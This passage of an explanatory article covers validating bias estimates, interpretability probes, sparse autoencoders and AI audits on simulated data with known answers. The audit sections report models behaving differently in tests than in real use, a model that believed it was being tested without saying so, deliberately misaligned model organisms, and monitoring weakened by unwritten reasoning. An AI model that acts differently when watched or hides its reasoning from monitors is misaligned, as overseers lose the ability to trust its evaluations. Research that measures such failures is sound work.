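# Synthetic data with known zero bias for validating interpretability and auditing methods

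## What does it mean to test a method on data whose bias is known to be zero?

Researchers who measure a bias in an AI system, look for a concept inside its network or search it for a hidden behaviour rarely have an independent record of the right answer. They can check their method by running it on artificial data, or an artificial model, for which they already know the right answer. In the simplest version, they set the effect they are testing for to exactly zero, so any effect the method reports comes from the method itself. Statisticians have long tested their procedures on simulated data, but the practice is newer in AI auditing and in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks.

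Suppose a company uses a language model as a judge to score answers to users' questions, and an analyst suspects that the judge favours long answers. The raw scores can't settle this, because long answers may be better. The analyst therefore collects human quality ratings for the same answers and fits a regression, a formula that predicts the judge's score from length and human rating. The weight on length should measure how much the judge favours longer answers of equal quality. The weight is 0.06, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer than average scores 0.06 points higher than an average-length answer of the same quality, on a scale where quality has a standard deviation of one point.

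The weight on length may reflect the judge's bias, or the analysis may have produced it, because human ratings are noisy. Controlling for a noisy rating only partly controls for quality, so the regression attributes some of quality's remaining effect to length, which tends to go with quality. To measure this error, a program draws artificial answers whose length and quality have a correlation of 0.3, adds rater noise with a quarter of the variance of quality, and gives each answer a judge's score that depends on quality and chance but not on length. Over many such data sets, the same regression still returns an average weight on length of about 0.06. A judge indifferent to length would therefore have produced the analyst's finding. If the simulated weights had centred on zero with little scatter, the analyst would have had reason to suspect the judge, or some property of the real answers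 that the simulation left out.

### Estimands, estimators and two meanings of bias

The *estimand* is the true quantity that the analyst wants to know, which here is the number of points the judge gives for extra length at equal quality. The *estimator* is the whole procedure that turns data into a reported answer, including the regression, any tuning, any rule for discarding odd cases, the choice of which result to report, and any automated judge that the procedure relies on. *Estimator error* is the part of the reported answer that the estimator introduces. It differs from one data set to the next, and its average over repeated data sets is the estimator's *statistical bias*. *Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on simulation studies, defines this bias as the average value of the estimator minus the target.

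Statistical bias is a property of the method, while a *nuisance bias* is a distortion in the data that nobody set out to measure but that can shift the estimate of something else. If the company uses its judge to compare two chatbots, the estimand is the difference in their quality, and the judge's preference for longer answers is a nuisance bias that favors the wordier chatbot. *Zero-bias data* are simulated data in which the nuisance bias is exactly zero. In the opening case, the length preference was itself the estimand because the analyst was trying to measure it, but setting it to zero works the same way.

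An estimator can look biased because it targets a different estimand from the one it is judged against. The chapter *Performance Measures* simulates a thousand trials in which whole schools receive a treatment, with an average effect per school of 0.30 standard deviations, and analyses them in three ways. Averaging within schools first gives a mean estimate of 0.300, a multilevel model gives 0.312, and ordinary linear regression gives 0.382. The regression estimate is higher because larger schools have larger effects and the regression counts every pupil equally, so it estimates the average effect per pupil. If that were the target, the regression would be unbiased and the other two methods would be biased. A known answer is therefore useful only to the extent that the quantity the builder fixed matches the quantity the method estimates.

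A *null control* is a data set or model that lacks the thing sought, or that the researcher believes lacks it. A *planted truth* is a feature, rule or behaviour that someone put in on purpose. Null controls test for false findings but cannot reveal missed ones, so a procedure that always reports zero passes all of them. A more plausible analysis might run the same regression, treat any weight below 0.20 as noise and report it as zero. It would do very well on zero-bias data, but it would also report zero for a judge whose true preference was 0.08, since the regression would return only about 0.14. Detecting this fault requires a test with a planted preference of that size.

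A test on data with a single known, nonzero bias cannot distinguish a constant error from a proportional one. If the simulated judge has a true preference of 0.20, the regression from the opening case returns about 0.26. The method could be adding 0.06 to every true value or increasing every true value by 30 per cent, and these errors need different corrections. Testing at zero bias distinguishes them, because a method with the constant error would return 0.06 and one with the proportional error would return zero.

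Many methods give a yes or no instead of a size. For these, the corresponding measures are the *false positive rate* (Type I error rate), the share of null controls on which the method reports a finding, and the *sensitivity* (power), the share of planted truths that it finds. Both are needed because a method that always reports a finding has perfect sensitivity.

### Interpretability methods as estimators

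When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or piece of a word. People can't tell what these numbers mean by reading them. Much interpretability research is based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with a network of three neurons. If their activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 over many contexts that involve cats, the line from the origin to the point (0.8, 0, 0.35) is the cat direction. Here, a *feature* is a property that the model represents as such a direction. Because neurons can combine in many ways, a model can represent far more features than it has neurons.

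A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a labelled property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. The researcher has to know beforehand what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training balances accurate reconstruction against the number of directions used at once. Researchers hope the learned directions match the features the model itself uses. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a very small language model, according to the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

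Both tools are estimators because they use a finite sample of texts to make a claim about the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that picked up apparent responses to social emotion in a dead fish, formally describes an interpretability method as taking a limited record of a network's computations and returning an estimated explanation. The record is limited because the researcher asks only some of the possible questions about the network, such as what it would output if a given component were switched off, and answers each using only some of the possible inputs. The explanation can therefore change with the sample. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams mapping the features of the same model got different results.

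*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways such an estimate can go wrong. It may vary with the sample, the random seed or the settings. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind may fit the network badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit it equally well. Finally, the quantity measured may not be the one in the claim, as when a probe reads a concept out of the activations and the researcher concludes that the network uses the concept. Null controls help with unstable estimates and many mismatched claims, but they do little about incompatible explanations that fit equally well. More data will not distinguish between these explanations, and scoring them against an answer key that lists only one will count the others as wrong.

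Some researchers would object to this description of their work. They would say that a network runs one particular algorithm, and that their task is to discover it rather than to fit a convenient summary. The paper replies that this realist view still requires evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so the statistical problem remains. That seems right for claims about a particular model. The paper exempts exploratory work, where a method only has to suggest hypotheses for later testing.

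The estimator often contains a language model too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE that works on the average activation over a whole conversation turn, and compares it with the usual word-by-word kind using Sonnet 4.6 as judge. The judge picked the right turn out of ten in 74 per cent of cases with the new features and 95 per cent with the usual ones, but it preferred the new features as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. That 77 per cent includes the effect of any bias the judge has towards abstract or tidy wording. An easy null control would be to give the judge two feature lists drawn at random from the same SAE, labelled as if they came from different ones, and check whether its preference stays at 50 per cent.

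### Audits as estimators

An *auditing method* is a procedure for checking whether a model has a hidden or unwanted behaviour. *Black-box* auditing uses only what the model writes and does, including any written reasoning, while *white-box* auditing also inspects its activations. For both, the estimand is something like how far the model behaves as intended in all the situations it may meet, and nobody can observe all of them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* starts from this problem and describes substitutes for observing every situation: fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that keep altering a task to find conditions under which the model misbehaves.

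Each substitute brings its own errors, and their direction is hard to predict. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, though one would expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test had some value for ranking models, but it misstated how often each would misbehave.

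To measure such errors, auditors need models whose behaviour they already know. They usually make them by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The result is a *model organism*, a language model deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour so that researchers can test methods for finding it. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice to learn about other animals.

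A recent tool shows why testing on cases with a known answer is attractive. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so their accuracy has to be tested separately. In one such test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, for which there was an answer key, and agents with the tool did better than agents without it. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and it pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers had no answer key for these cases and had to look for support from other methods.

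### Known by construction, by training and by assumption

Some "known answers" are much more certain than others. In the simulated judge data, the answer is known *by construction*, because a formula generated every score and anyone can read the formula to confirm that it doesn't include length. A programming error could spoil the data, but there is no real judge whose preferences could differ from the formula. The answer is known in the same way for artificial activations that a program makes by adding up chosen directions.

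We know how a model organism behaves because someone trained the network until it behaved in a certain way on the examples they checked. This is good evidence about those examples, but it does not show what the network does on other inputs or how it produces the behaviour internally. The training may also have changed other things that a method then detects, so an auditing tool that flags a model organism may have found the planted behaviour or only other effects of the fine-tuning.

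When an ordinary model serves as a clean comparison, it is only assumed to be clean, because no one has seen it misbehave in the relevant way or trained it to. For real language models this is often the only null control available, and if the assumption is wrong, the measured error rate is wrong too. Suppose a method flags 8 of 100 supposedly clean models, for an apparent false positive rate of 8 per cent. If 3 of the 8 do have the behaviour and everyone had missed it, the test has counted three correct detections as errors. The method actually made 5 errors on 97 clean models, a rate of a little over 5 per cent.

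The three kinds trade certainty for realism. The simulated judge is fully known, but it resembles a real judge only as far as its author managed to make it. The released model is real, but we can only guess the correct answer for it. Model organisms fall in between on both counts, which explains much of their appeal and most of the disputes about them.

### Interpretability tools in use

Until recently, little depended on the error rates of these methods because their results went mainly into research papers. During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks towards practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team has since made a similar shift, as Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published on 3 December. Anthropic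 now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Black-box monitoring may be getting weaker, which is part of the reason for the shift. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than a predecessor's. The white-box tools that might compensate are new. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, states that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

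The rarer a monitor's target is, the more reliable the monitor has to be. If a monitor reads a million transcripts a day and ten contain real misconduct, a false positive rate of one in a thousand and a sensitivity of 80 per cent will produce about 1,008 alerts, of which eight are genuine. To work this out, the operator has to measure the false positive rate on null controls and the sensitivity on planted truths. Neither can be measured from the day's traffic, because nobody has labelled the ten transcripts that contain misconduct.

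## How is an estimator's own error measured from simulated data?

The test that returned 0.06 for an indifferent judge is a simulation study, a standard statistical procedure. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2017) found that 199 of the 264 research articles in the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine* included at least one simulation study.

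The simulator, the program that generates the data, has two settings that matter here: θ, the quantity of interest, and b, the nuisance bias. In the judge example they are the same number, because the length preference is itself the quantity of interest. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a simulator that produces data from θ, b and chance, and set b to exactly zero.
2. Generate R data sets with the size and design of the real one, including its group sizes, number of raters and missing entries.
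3. Run the estimator on every data set exactly as on the real one.
4. Compare the R answers with θ, and report their mean error, their spread, the false positive rate and the coverage.

*Coverage* is the share of runs in which the estimator's interval, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval, contains the true value. The table gives the formulas, which follow *Performance Measures*. T is the answer from one run, and T̄ and S are the average and standard deviation over all runs. The last column applies the formulas to the judge example, assuming that the program makes 400 data sets and that the weight on length varies by chance by about 0.04 between data sets.

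| Measure | Formula | Monte Carlo standard error | Judge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | T̄ − θ | S/√R | 0.065 ± 0.002 |
| Spread | S = √(Σ(T − T̄)²/(R − 1)) | about S/√(2R) | 0.040 ± 0.001 |
| False positive rate | p = share of runs that report an effect when the truth is zero | √(p(1 − p)/R) | 37% ± 2.4 points |
| Coverage | q = share of intervals that contain θ | √(q(1 − q)/R) | 63% ± 2.4 points |

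An analyst who tests the weight at the usual 5 per cent level would therefore wrongly report bias in an indifferent judge in 37 per cent of studies. The matching 95 per cent interval would contain the true value in only 63 per cent of studies, because it excludes zero exactly when the test reports an effect. Collecting four times as many answers makes this worse. The spread halves to 0.02 but the mean error stays at 0.065, so the false positive rate rises to about 90 per cent. An error rate from small simulated data sets is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on a large real one.

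The *Monte Carlo standard error* measures how much a result would change if someone reran the simulation with new random numbers. For the mean error, it is the spread divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.04/√400 = 0.002. It is easy to confuse with the spread of 0.04, which is the uncertainty in one real study. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error but would not reduce the spread. Morris and colleagues complain that few published simulation studies report the Monte Carlo standard error.

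Measuring a low error rate takes many more runs. To measure a false positive rate of one in a thousand to within a tenth of its value, a researcher needs about 100,000 null controls, since the estimate then rests on about 100 false alarms. That many regressions on simulated numbers take little compute, but a method that requires a new language model for each control would take a great deal.

### Ways to get the zero wrong

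The estimator must receive only what a real analyst would have. The simulator stores the true quality of every answer, and if the regression used that instead of the noisy human rating, the test would miss the false weight of 0.065 that would still appear in the real study. The estimator also includes whatever the analyst does when something fails. If the software cannot fit a model, analysts try a different one, and Morris and colleagues point out that a simulation can evaluate that whole procedure.

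The bias should be set to zero in the formula that generates the data, but not forced to zero in each sample. Even at equal quality, scores and length will be somewhat associated by chance in any one simulated data set. Adjusting every data set to remove that association would remove the sampling noise that the test is supposed to measure.

Resampling an old data set does not give a true bias of zero either. Suppose an earlier study found no significant length preference, and a researcher resamples its answers to create null controls. The preference in that study's data was almost certainly not exactly zero, and that preference becomes the true value for every new sample.

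A data set can also be null for one method but not for another. *Performance Measures* repeats its simulated school trial with the average effect per school set to zero, but larger schools still have larger effects. The average effect per pupil is then about 0.09 standard deviations, so a regression that estimates the effect per pupil correctly reports a nonzero effect. The simulator would have to set the average effect per pupil to zero as well to test that regression for false positives.

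### Why mean error and spread need separate figures

The *mean squared error*, a common score for accuracy, equals the squared mean error plus the squared spread. A method can therefore improve its score by giving more consistent answers, even if its average answer moves away from the truth. Kay (2022) demonstrated this in *The risk of bias in denoising methods*, using methods that remove noise from brain-imaging data. Kay added random noise to clean signals to produce repeated measurements, then ran each method on each measurement separately.

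One simulation used a brain scan as the clean signal. Two smoothing methods recovered it about equally well, as measured by the correlation between their output and the clean scan. But one method blurred the fine folds of the cortex in every copy, so averaging more copies could not restore them. The other method adapts its smoothing to the structures in the image and reduced the noise with little or no bias.

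Another simulation had 10 units, such as neurons, responding to 50 conditions in a pattern with exactly four dimensions. Kay compressed each noisy measurement with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. Keeping three directions gave the lowest total error, even though it discards a real dimension. Keeping four caused noticeable bias because noise tilts the directions the analysis finds, but keeping six caused almost none. A researcher who chose the number of directions by total error could easily have concluded that the pattern had three dimensions.

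In the remaining simulation, a curve-fitting method was almost unbiased and had the lowest total error. Kay generated the true signal with the same formula that the method fits, and notes that the result might not hold with a different formula. A simulator that shares assumptions with one of the methods gives that method an advantage it may not have on real data.

Kay measured bias as the absolute distance between the average result and the truth, in standard errors. This measure is above zero even for an unbiased method, so Kay simulated unbiased measurements as a null control, found that they scored about 0.70, and used that value as the baseline for all the comparisons.

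### A spread between groups that do not differ

Many audits test whether a system works equally well for different groups, but their estimators can show a difference where none exists. Suppose a researcher tests a chatbot on 100 prompts in each of ten languages and measures unequal treatment by the standard deviation of the ten failure rates. In the simulator, every language has a true failure rate of 20 per cent, so the true standard deviation is zero. Each observed rate still varies by chance, with a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.0016, so the estimated standard deviation is about √0.0016 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

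If the real data show a similar overall failure rate and a spread of 5 points, the researcher can correct for sampling noise by subtracting variances, because the variances of independent sources of variation add. The observed variance is 25 squared points and sampling accounts for 16, which leaves 9, a true spread of 3 points. Subtracting the spreads directly would wrongly give 1 point.

The best estimate of 3 points is uncertain. If all ten languages had the same failure rate, chance would still produce a spread of 5 points or more in about 12 per cent of data sets, so the researcher has only weak evidence that the true figure is above zero.

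The estimator's error at a true spread of zero does not apply at other values. When the true spread is zero, the estimator is 4 points too high. When the true spread is 3 points, it returns about 5, which is 2 too high, and when the true spread is 10 points, it returns about 10.8, which is less than 1 too high. The error in the variance, however, is about 16 squared points in all three cases. Before applying a correction measured at zero to other values, a researcher should check whether the error stays constant on some scale and, if it does, make the correction on that scale.

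In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same upward error in all six summary measures of group disparity they examined, including measures in Microsoft's and IBM's fairness software. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The error grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer people. A company could therefore conclude that its model treats speakers of 40 languages less equally than people in 15 age bands, even when the true disparities are identical.

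Lum and colleagues estimate the sampling variance of each group's result and subtract the average from the observed variance between groups. They tested this correction on 100 groups of 50 people, with the model 80 per cent accurate for every group. Sampling alone gives such groups an apparent spread of 5.7 percentage points, and the corrected estimates centred on zero, the true value. Lum and colleagues also follow the common convention of rounding negative variance estimates up to zero. When the true variance is zero, this reintroduces a small upward error because negative errors no longer offset positive ones.

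Correcting the estimate did not fix its confidence interval. Lum and colleagues first used the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the observed data, recalculates the estimate on each and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. In 1,000 simulations with equal groups, none of the intervals contained the true value of zero, with or without the correction. Resampling adds a second round of sampling noise to that already in the data. In the ten-language example, it would raise the variance from 16 to about 32 squared points, and the correction would remove only 16. When Lum and colleagues subtracted the variance from both rounds, the share of intervals containing the true value rose to 99.7 per cent for equal groups. It was 94.9 per cent, close to the intended 95, when accuracy ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across equally sized groups.

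The double correction changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, then compared how often it correctly identified high earners across racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero disparity, but the doubly corrected ones included it. The uncorrected result was weaker evidence than it looked, because a variance is positive whenever any two groups differ at all, so an interval made of such variances almost never reaches zero. The corrected result leaves open whether a disparity exists, because some groups were very small, with the oldest age band making up 0.1 per cent of the test data.

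### Response curves

Running the simulator at several planted values of b produces a *response curve*, a plot of the average estimate against the true value. If the points lie on a straight line, two numbers describe the estimator's error:

b̂ = c + (1 + m)b

Here b̂ is the average estimate. The *offset* c is the constant part of the error and the *slope error* m is the proportional part, so both are zero for an unbiased method.

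The regression in the judge example has an offset of 0.065 and no slope error. Suppose the analyst also measures length imprecisely, perhaps by counting lines on a screen, with an error variance one quarter of the variance of length. The offset becomes about 0.05 and the slope error about −0.21. The regression then estimates planted preferences of 0, 0.24 and 0.50 as 0.05, 0.24 and 0.44. An analyst who tested the method only at 0.24 would have found no error, because the offset and the slope error cancel there.

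To correct a real estimate for bias, the analyst subtracts c and divides by 1 + m. An estimate of 0.21 becomes (0.21 − 0.05)/0.79, or about 0.20. The correction changes the estimate only slightly, but dividing by 0.79 makes its standard error 27 per cent larger.

Astronomers use this line to calibrate measurements of *shear*, the slight stretching of distant galaxies' images by the gravity of matter in front of them. They draw artificial galaxies, stretch them by a known amount, blur them as a telescope would and run the measurement software. *Practical Weak Lensing Shear Measurement with Metacalibration* (2017) includes a set of simulations that measures both the offset and the slope error with a single planted value. Shear has two components, and the simulated galaxies had a true shear of 0.02 in one and zero in the other. The telescope's blur was lopsided only in the component with zero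 shear. Any shear the software measured in that component was an offset, and the other component gave the slope error.

An estimator's response can be curved, so *The Shear TEsting Programme 1*, an early comparison of shear methods, added a term for curvature. Two of the analyses had slope errors of only about 1 per cent, but one of them weighted galaxies in a way that made it less accurate at larger shears. The spread between groups also has a curved response, so no single pair of c and m fits it. When the results are plotted as variances, they lie close to a straight line with an offset of 16 squared points and no slope error.

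A slope error also applies only to the kind of data it was measured on. *KiDS-Legacy calibration* (2022), from a survey of the southern sky, warns against applying one average correction to all galaxies unless the simulations represent the data perfectly. It recommends estimating the error separately for each kind of galaxy and amount of blur. An AI auditor would have the same problem if they averaged a correction over short factual answers and long essays, but the real data contained mostly essays.

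### Errors that depend on where the truth lies

In cosmology, a response curve for one quantity may change with the true values of others. The Dark Energy Survey maps galaxies to estimate, among other things, how much matter the universe contains and how strongly it clumps. *A Systematic Study of Projection Biases in Weak Lensing Analysis* (Chintalapati, Gutierrez and Wang, 2021) tested the survey's first-year analysis on synthetic data calculated from the same theory the analysis assumes. The data contained no measurement errors and the theory was correct for them, so any difference between the results and the true values came from the analysis.

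The analysis has 26 adjustable parameters, and the data only weakly constrain four of them. For each of these four, the analysis averages over a range of values that the researchers fixed in advance. If the true value lies near one end of the range, the average leaves out plausible values beyond that end but includes those on the other side. Because these parameters are correlated with the amount and clumping of matter, the lopsided average also shifts the estimates of those two quantities away from their true values.

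Chintalapati and colleagues tried 84 combinations of true values. Some shifted the results by more than 1.5 times their stated uncertainty. Intervals that should have contained the true value 68 per cent of the time did so as little as 27 per cent of the time, even though some were wider than necessary, mainly because they were centred in the wrong place.

Full coverage tests, with fresh noise in every run, needed so much computing that the team ran them for only five combinations. For the rest, they ran the analysis once on data without noise, after checking that this gave about the same shift. Even so, the study took five months on 1,728 processors. The shortcut suits any slow estimator whose response to noise is roughly symmetrical, but it measures only the mean error, so the team had to extrapolate coverage for the other combinations from the five full tests.

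More data would shrink many of these shifts, because the data would begin to determine the four weak parameters. In the judge example, more data did not help, because every new rating was as noisy as the old ones. Repeating a simulation at a larger sample size shows whether an estimator's error is the kind that shrinks with more data.

Researchers still use the same test. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026), an initial set of synthetic data gave shifts of more than half the stated uncertainty in every parameter of interest. The researchers then generated data from the values that best fitted the real observations. The shifts fell below half the uncertainty under the simpler of two models of how galaxies trace matter, but most were between half and the full uncertainty under the more complex one. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2026), which uses a different galaxy survey, found shifts below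 about a quarter of the uncertainty for every parameter except the clumping of matter, which shifted by 0.45 of the uncertainty. That shift was in the opposite direction to the change the researchers had reported from the real data, so it could not have caused that change.

A paired comparison can measure the bias from a nuisance effect even when the analysis has its own error. In its study of galaxy clusters, *Dark Energy Survey* (2025) analyzes the same synthetic data with and without a planted distortion and compares the results. Comparing the distorted results with the true values would mix the distortion's effect with the analysis's existing error. In that study, a distortion is acceptable if it shifts the result by less than 0.3 of the expected statistical uncertainty. An auditor could similarly run a full audit twice on the same simulated answers, once with a length preference in the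 judge and once without. The difference between the two results measures the preference's effect on the audit, but not the audit's remaining error.

### Correcting an estimate or widening its uncertainty

Particle physicists often widen the estimate's stated uncertainty without changing the estimate itself. Higgs bosons that decay into two photons add a small bump to a smooth background of other photon pairs. Physicists count Higgs events by fitting a bump and a smooth curve to the data together. If the curve has slightly the wrong shape, the size of the fitted bump changes to make up the difference.

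In *Measurement of Higgs boson production in the diphoton decay channel* (2014), the ATLAS experiment at CERN tested for false signals by running the full fit on simulated samples that contained no Higgs events. In one category the fit produced up to 6.7 Higgs events, about 5 per cent of the number expected in the real data. ATLAS accepted a background curve only if this false signal stayed below 10 per cent of the expected signal or below 20 per cent of the statistical uncertainty in the background. The curve had to pass at every candidate mass in a range fixed beforehand. ATLAS then chose the passing curve with the fewest free parameters and added its largest false signal to the uncertainty without subtracting it from the result. Subtracting it would have required the simulated background to be accurate to within a few events in a category with 24,080 real ones.

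CMS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the same collider, set a limit low enough that the error could be ignored. *Observation of a new boson with mass near 125 GeV* (2013) required the false signal to be at least five times smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Adding an error of that size as a variance increases the total uncertainty by only 2 per cent. Nobody knew the true formula for the background, so the team generated backgrounds from four formulas, and only polynomial curves met the limit on all four. The judge regression would far exceed this limit, since its mean error is 1.6 times its spread.

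Subtracting an error makes sense when its cause is known and its size depends on things the analyst can measure. Sampling noise between groups meets both conditions, because the failure rates and group sizes in the real data determine its size. Analysts can sometimes calculate the correction directly from the real data. *The DECADE cosmic shear project I* (2025) removes most of the offset by subtracting the average shape of the galaxies in its catalogue, and uses simulations mainly for the slope error.

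The judge example falls in between, because its offset depends on how noisy the human ratings are. The simulation set the noise variance to a quarter of the variance of quality. If the true figure were a tenth, the offset would be 0.03, and if it were a half, the offset would be 0.11. The Monte Carlo standard error of 0.002 doesn't include this uncertainty, because every run used the same assumption. Without better information, the analyst should report that the observed weight of 0.06 is compatible with a true preference from −0.05 to 0.03, before adding sampling error. If two people independently rated a few hundred of the same answers, the analyst could estimate the noise from their disagreement and subtract a much more precise offset.

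## What do methods report when there is nothing to find?

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan as if the fish had been judging their emotions. Standard methods of the time found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to follow the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels. The analysis tested each voxel separately and did not correct for the number of tests. With 50,000 voxels and a threshold that gives one false positive per thousand tests, about 50 voxels will pass by chance.

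Adding a correction does not guarantee the right error rate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson showed in 2016 that widely used procedures for judging the size of active regions in brain scans also gave too many false positives. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar check on neural networks by randomising their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove the output, still looked plausible afterwards.

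### A language model that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon test on BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers took 300 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. For every layer of the network, they averaged the activations over each sentence, extracted the principal components and checked which ones correlated with the labels. Several did at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect these correlations to survive that correction. They also trained a simple probe on the activations, and it predicted the labels of unseen sentences better than chance.

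The probe, by contrast, succeeds because a random BERT gives each word an arbitrary list of 768 numbers that is the same every time the word appears. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so the average over a sentence keeps a trace of each word. The probe can learn that the trace of "dreadful" goes with negative reviews. The activations do carry information about sentiment, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to recognise it.

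The paper distinguishes four kinds of error. The chance correlations are an example of estimation error, and the misread probe is an example of a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim.

To find out what training added, a researcher can run the same method on B networks with random weights and compute

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. If 3 out of 100 do, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The added ones count the trained network as one of the draws, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold however small B is. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough for a single test at the 5 per cent level. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT, and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for that, needs at least 239.

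The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. Sentiment probes trained on 1,000 film-review sentences beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks in any layer. The margin over the random networks grew in the later layers, so a larger test might find a difference. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on random networks only in the middle layers, and by much less than they beat guessing. The other layers still carry this information, because a word's part of speech can usually be inferred from the word itself, and random layers preserve information about which word it is.

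The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The researchers kept the trained *embeddings*, the lookup table that turns each word or piece of a word into numbers, and randomised only the blocks that process those numbers. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Random blocks lowered this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, while trained blocks did slightly better. The final trained layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so the network learns some geography beyond its embeddings. But the embeddings alone beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations, and a researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the blocks with all the geographic information.

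### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAEs raise the same problem, because their features often come with descriptions that sound convincing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on three random versions of the same models. The first version had Pythia's weights from before training. For the second, they redrew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings.

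They scored 100 features from each SAE by *automated interpretability*. A 70-billion-weight Llama model read passages that activate a feature and wrote a description of it. The same model then saw passages with certain words marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the feature was active on those words. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores from trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, but for the smallest one, the random networks scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise for each occurrence of a word, so that no word had a consistent representation, and scores fell to about chance. The judge was therefore not approving whatever description it read, and the features in the random networks did respond to roughly what their descriptions said.

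Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. A feature that responds only to "file" has a spread of zero. The spread increased with depth in the trained networks but stayed low in the random networks, where most features seem to have detected one or a few particular tokens. However, a high spread alone isn't enough to identify abstract features, because the pure noise control had a high spread in every layer.

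Random layers can preserve the structure of text. Suppose the embedding of a text is x = Dz, where z is a long list of properties, nearly all of them zero, and each column of D is the direction of one property. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. The same few properties are still active but have new directions, which an SAE can often find. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random network with such steps made its outputs easier to describe with a few active features, even when the inputs were noise. They leave open how much of the structure in random language models is preserved from the text and how much the models create.

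Some interpretability researchers thought the result revealed little about SAEs. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to score, since any judge can check the prediction "activates on this token". Others noted that Anthropic had run the same control in 2023 on a one-layer model. Its researchers found many single-token features in the random version. They also found features that fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or other recognisable text, but could find no sensible description of them.

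This explains the high scores, but a high average still isn't evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned, because an SAE can get the same average by detecting single tokens in a random network. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks, and they cite earlier work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A chess concept such as a fork depends on the positions of several pieces, whereas many concepts in language have their own word, which even a random network can pass on.

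### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is in a given context, and a decoder, which stores each feature's direction. They trained three restricted versions. The *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions throughout training, and the *frozen encoder* keeps its random weights. The *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

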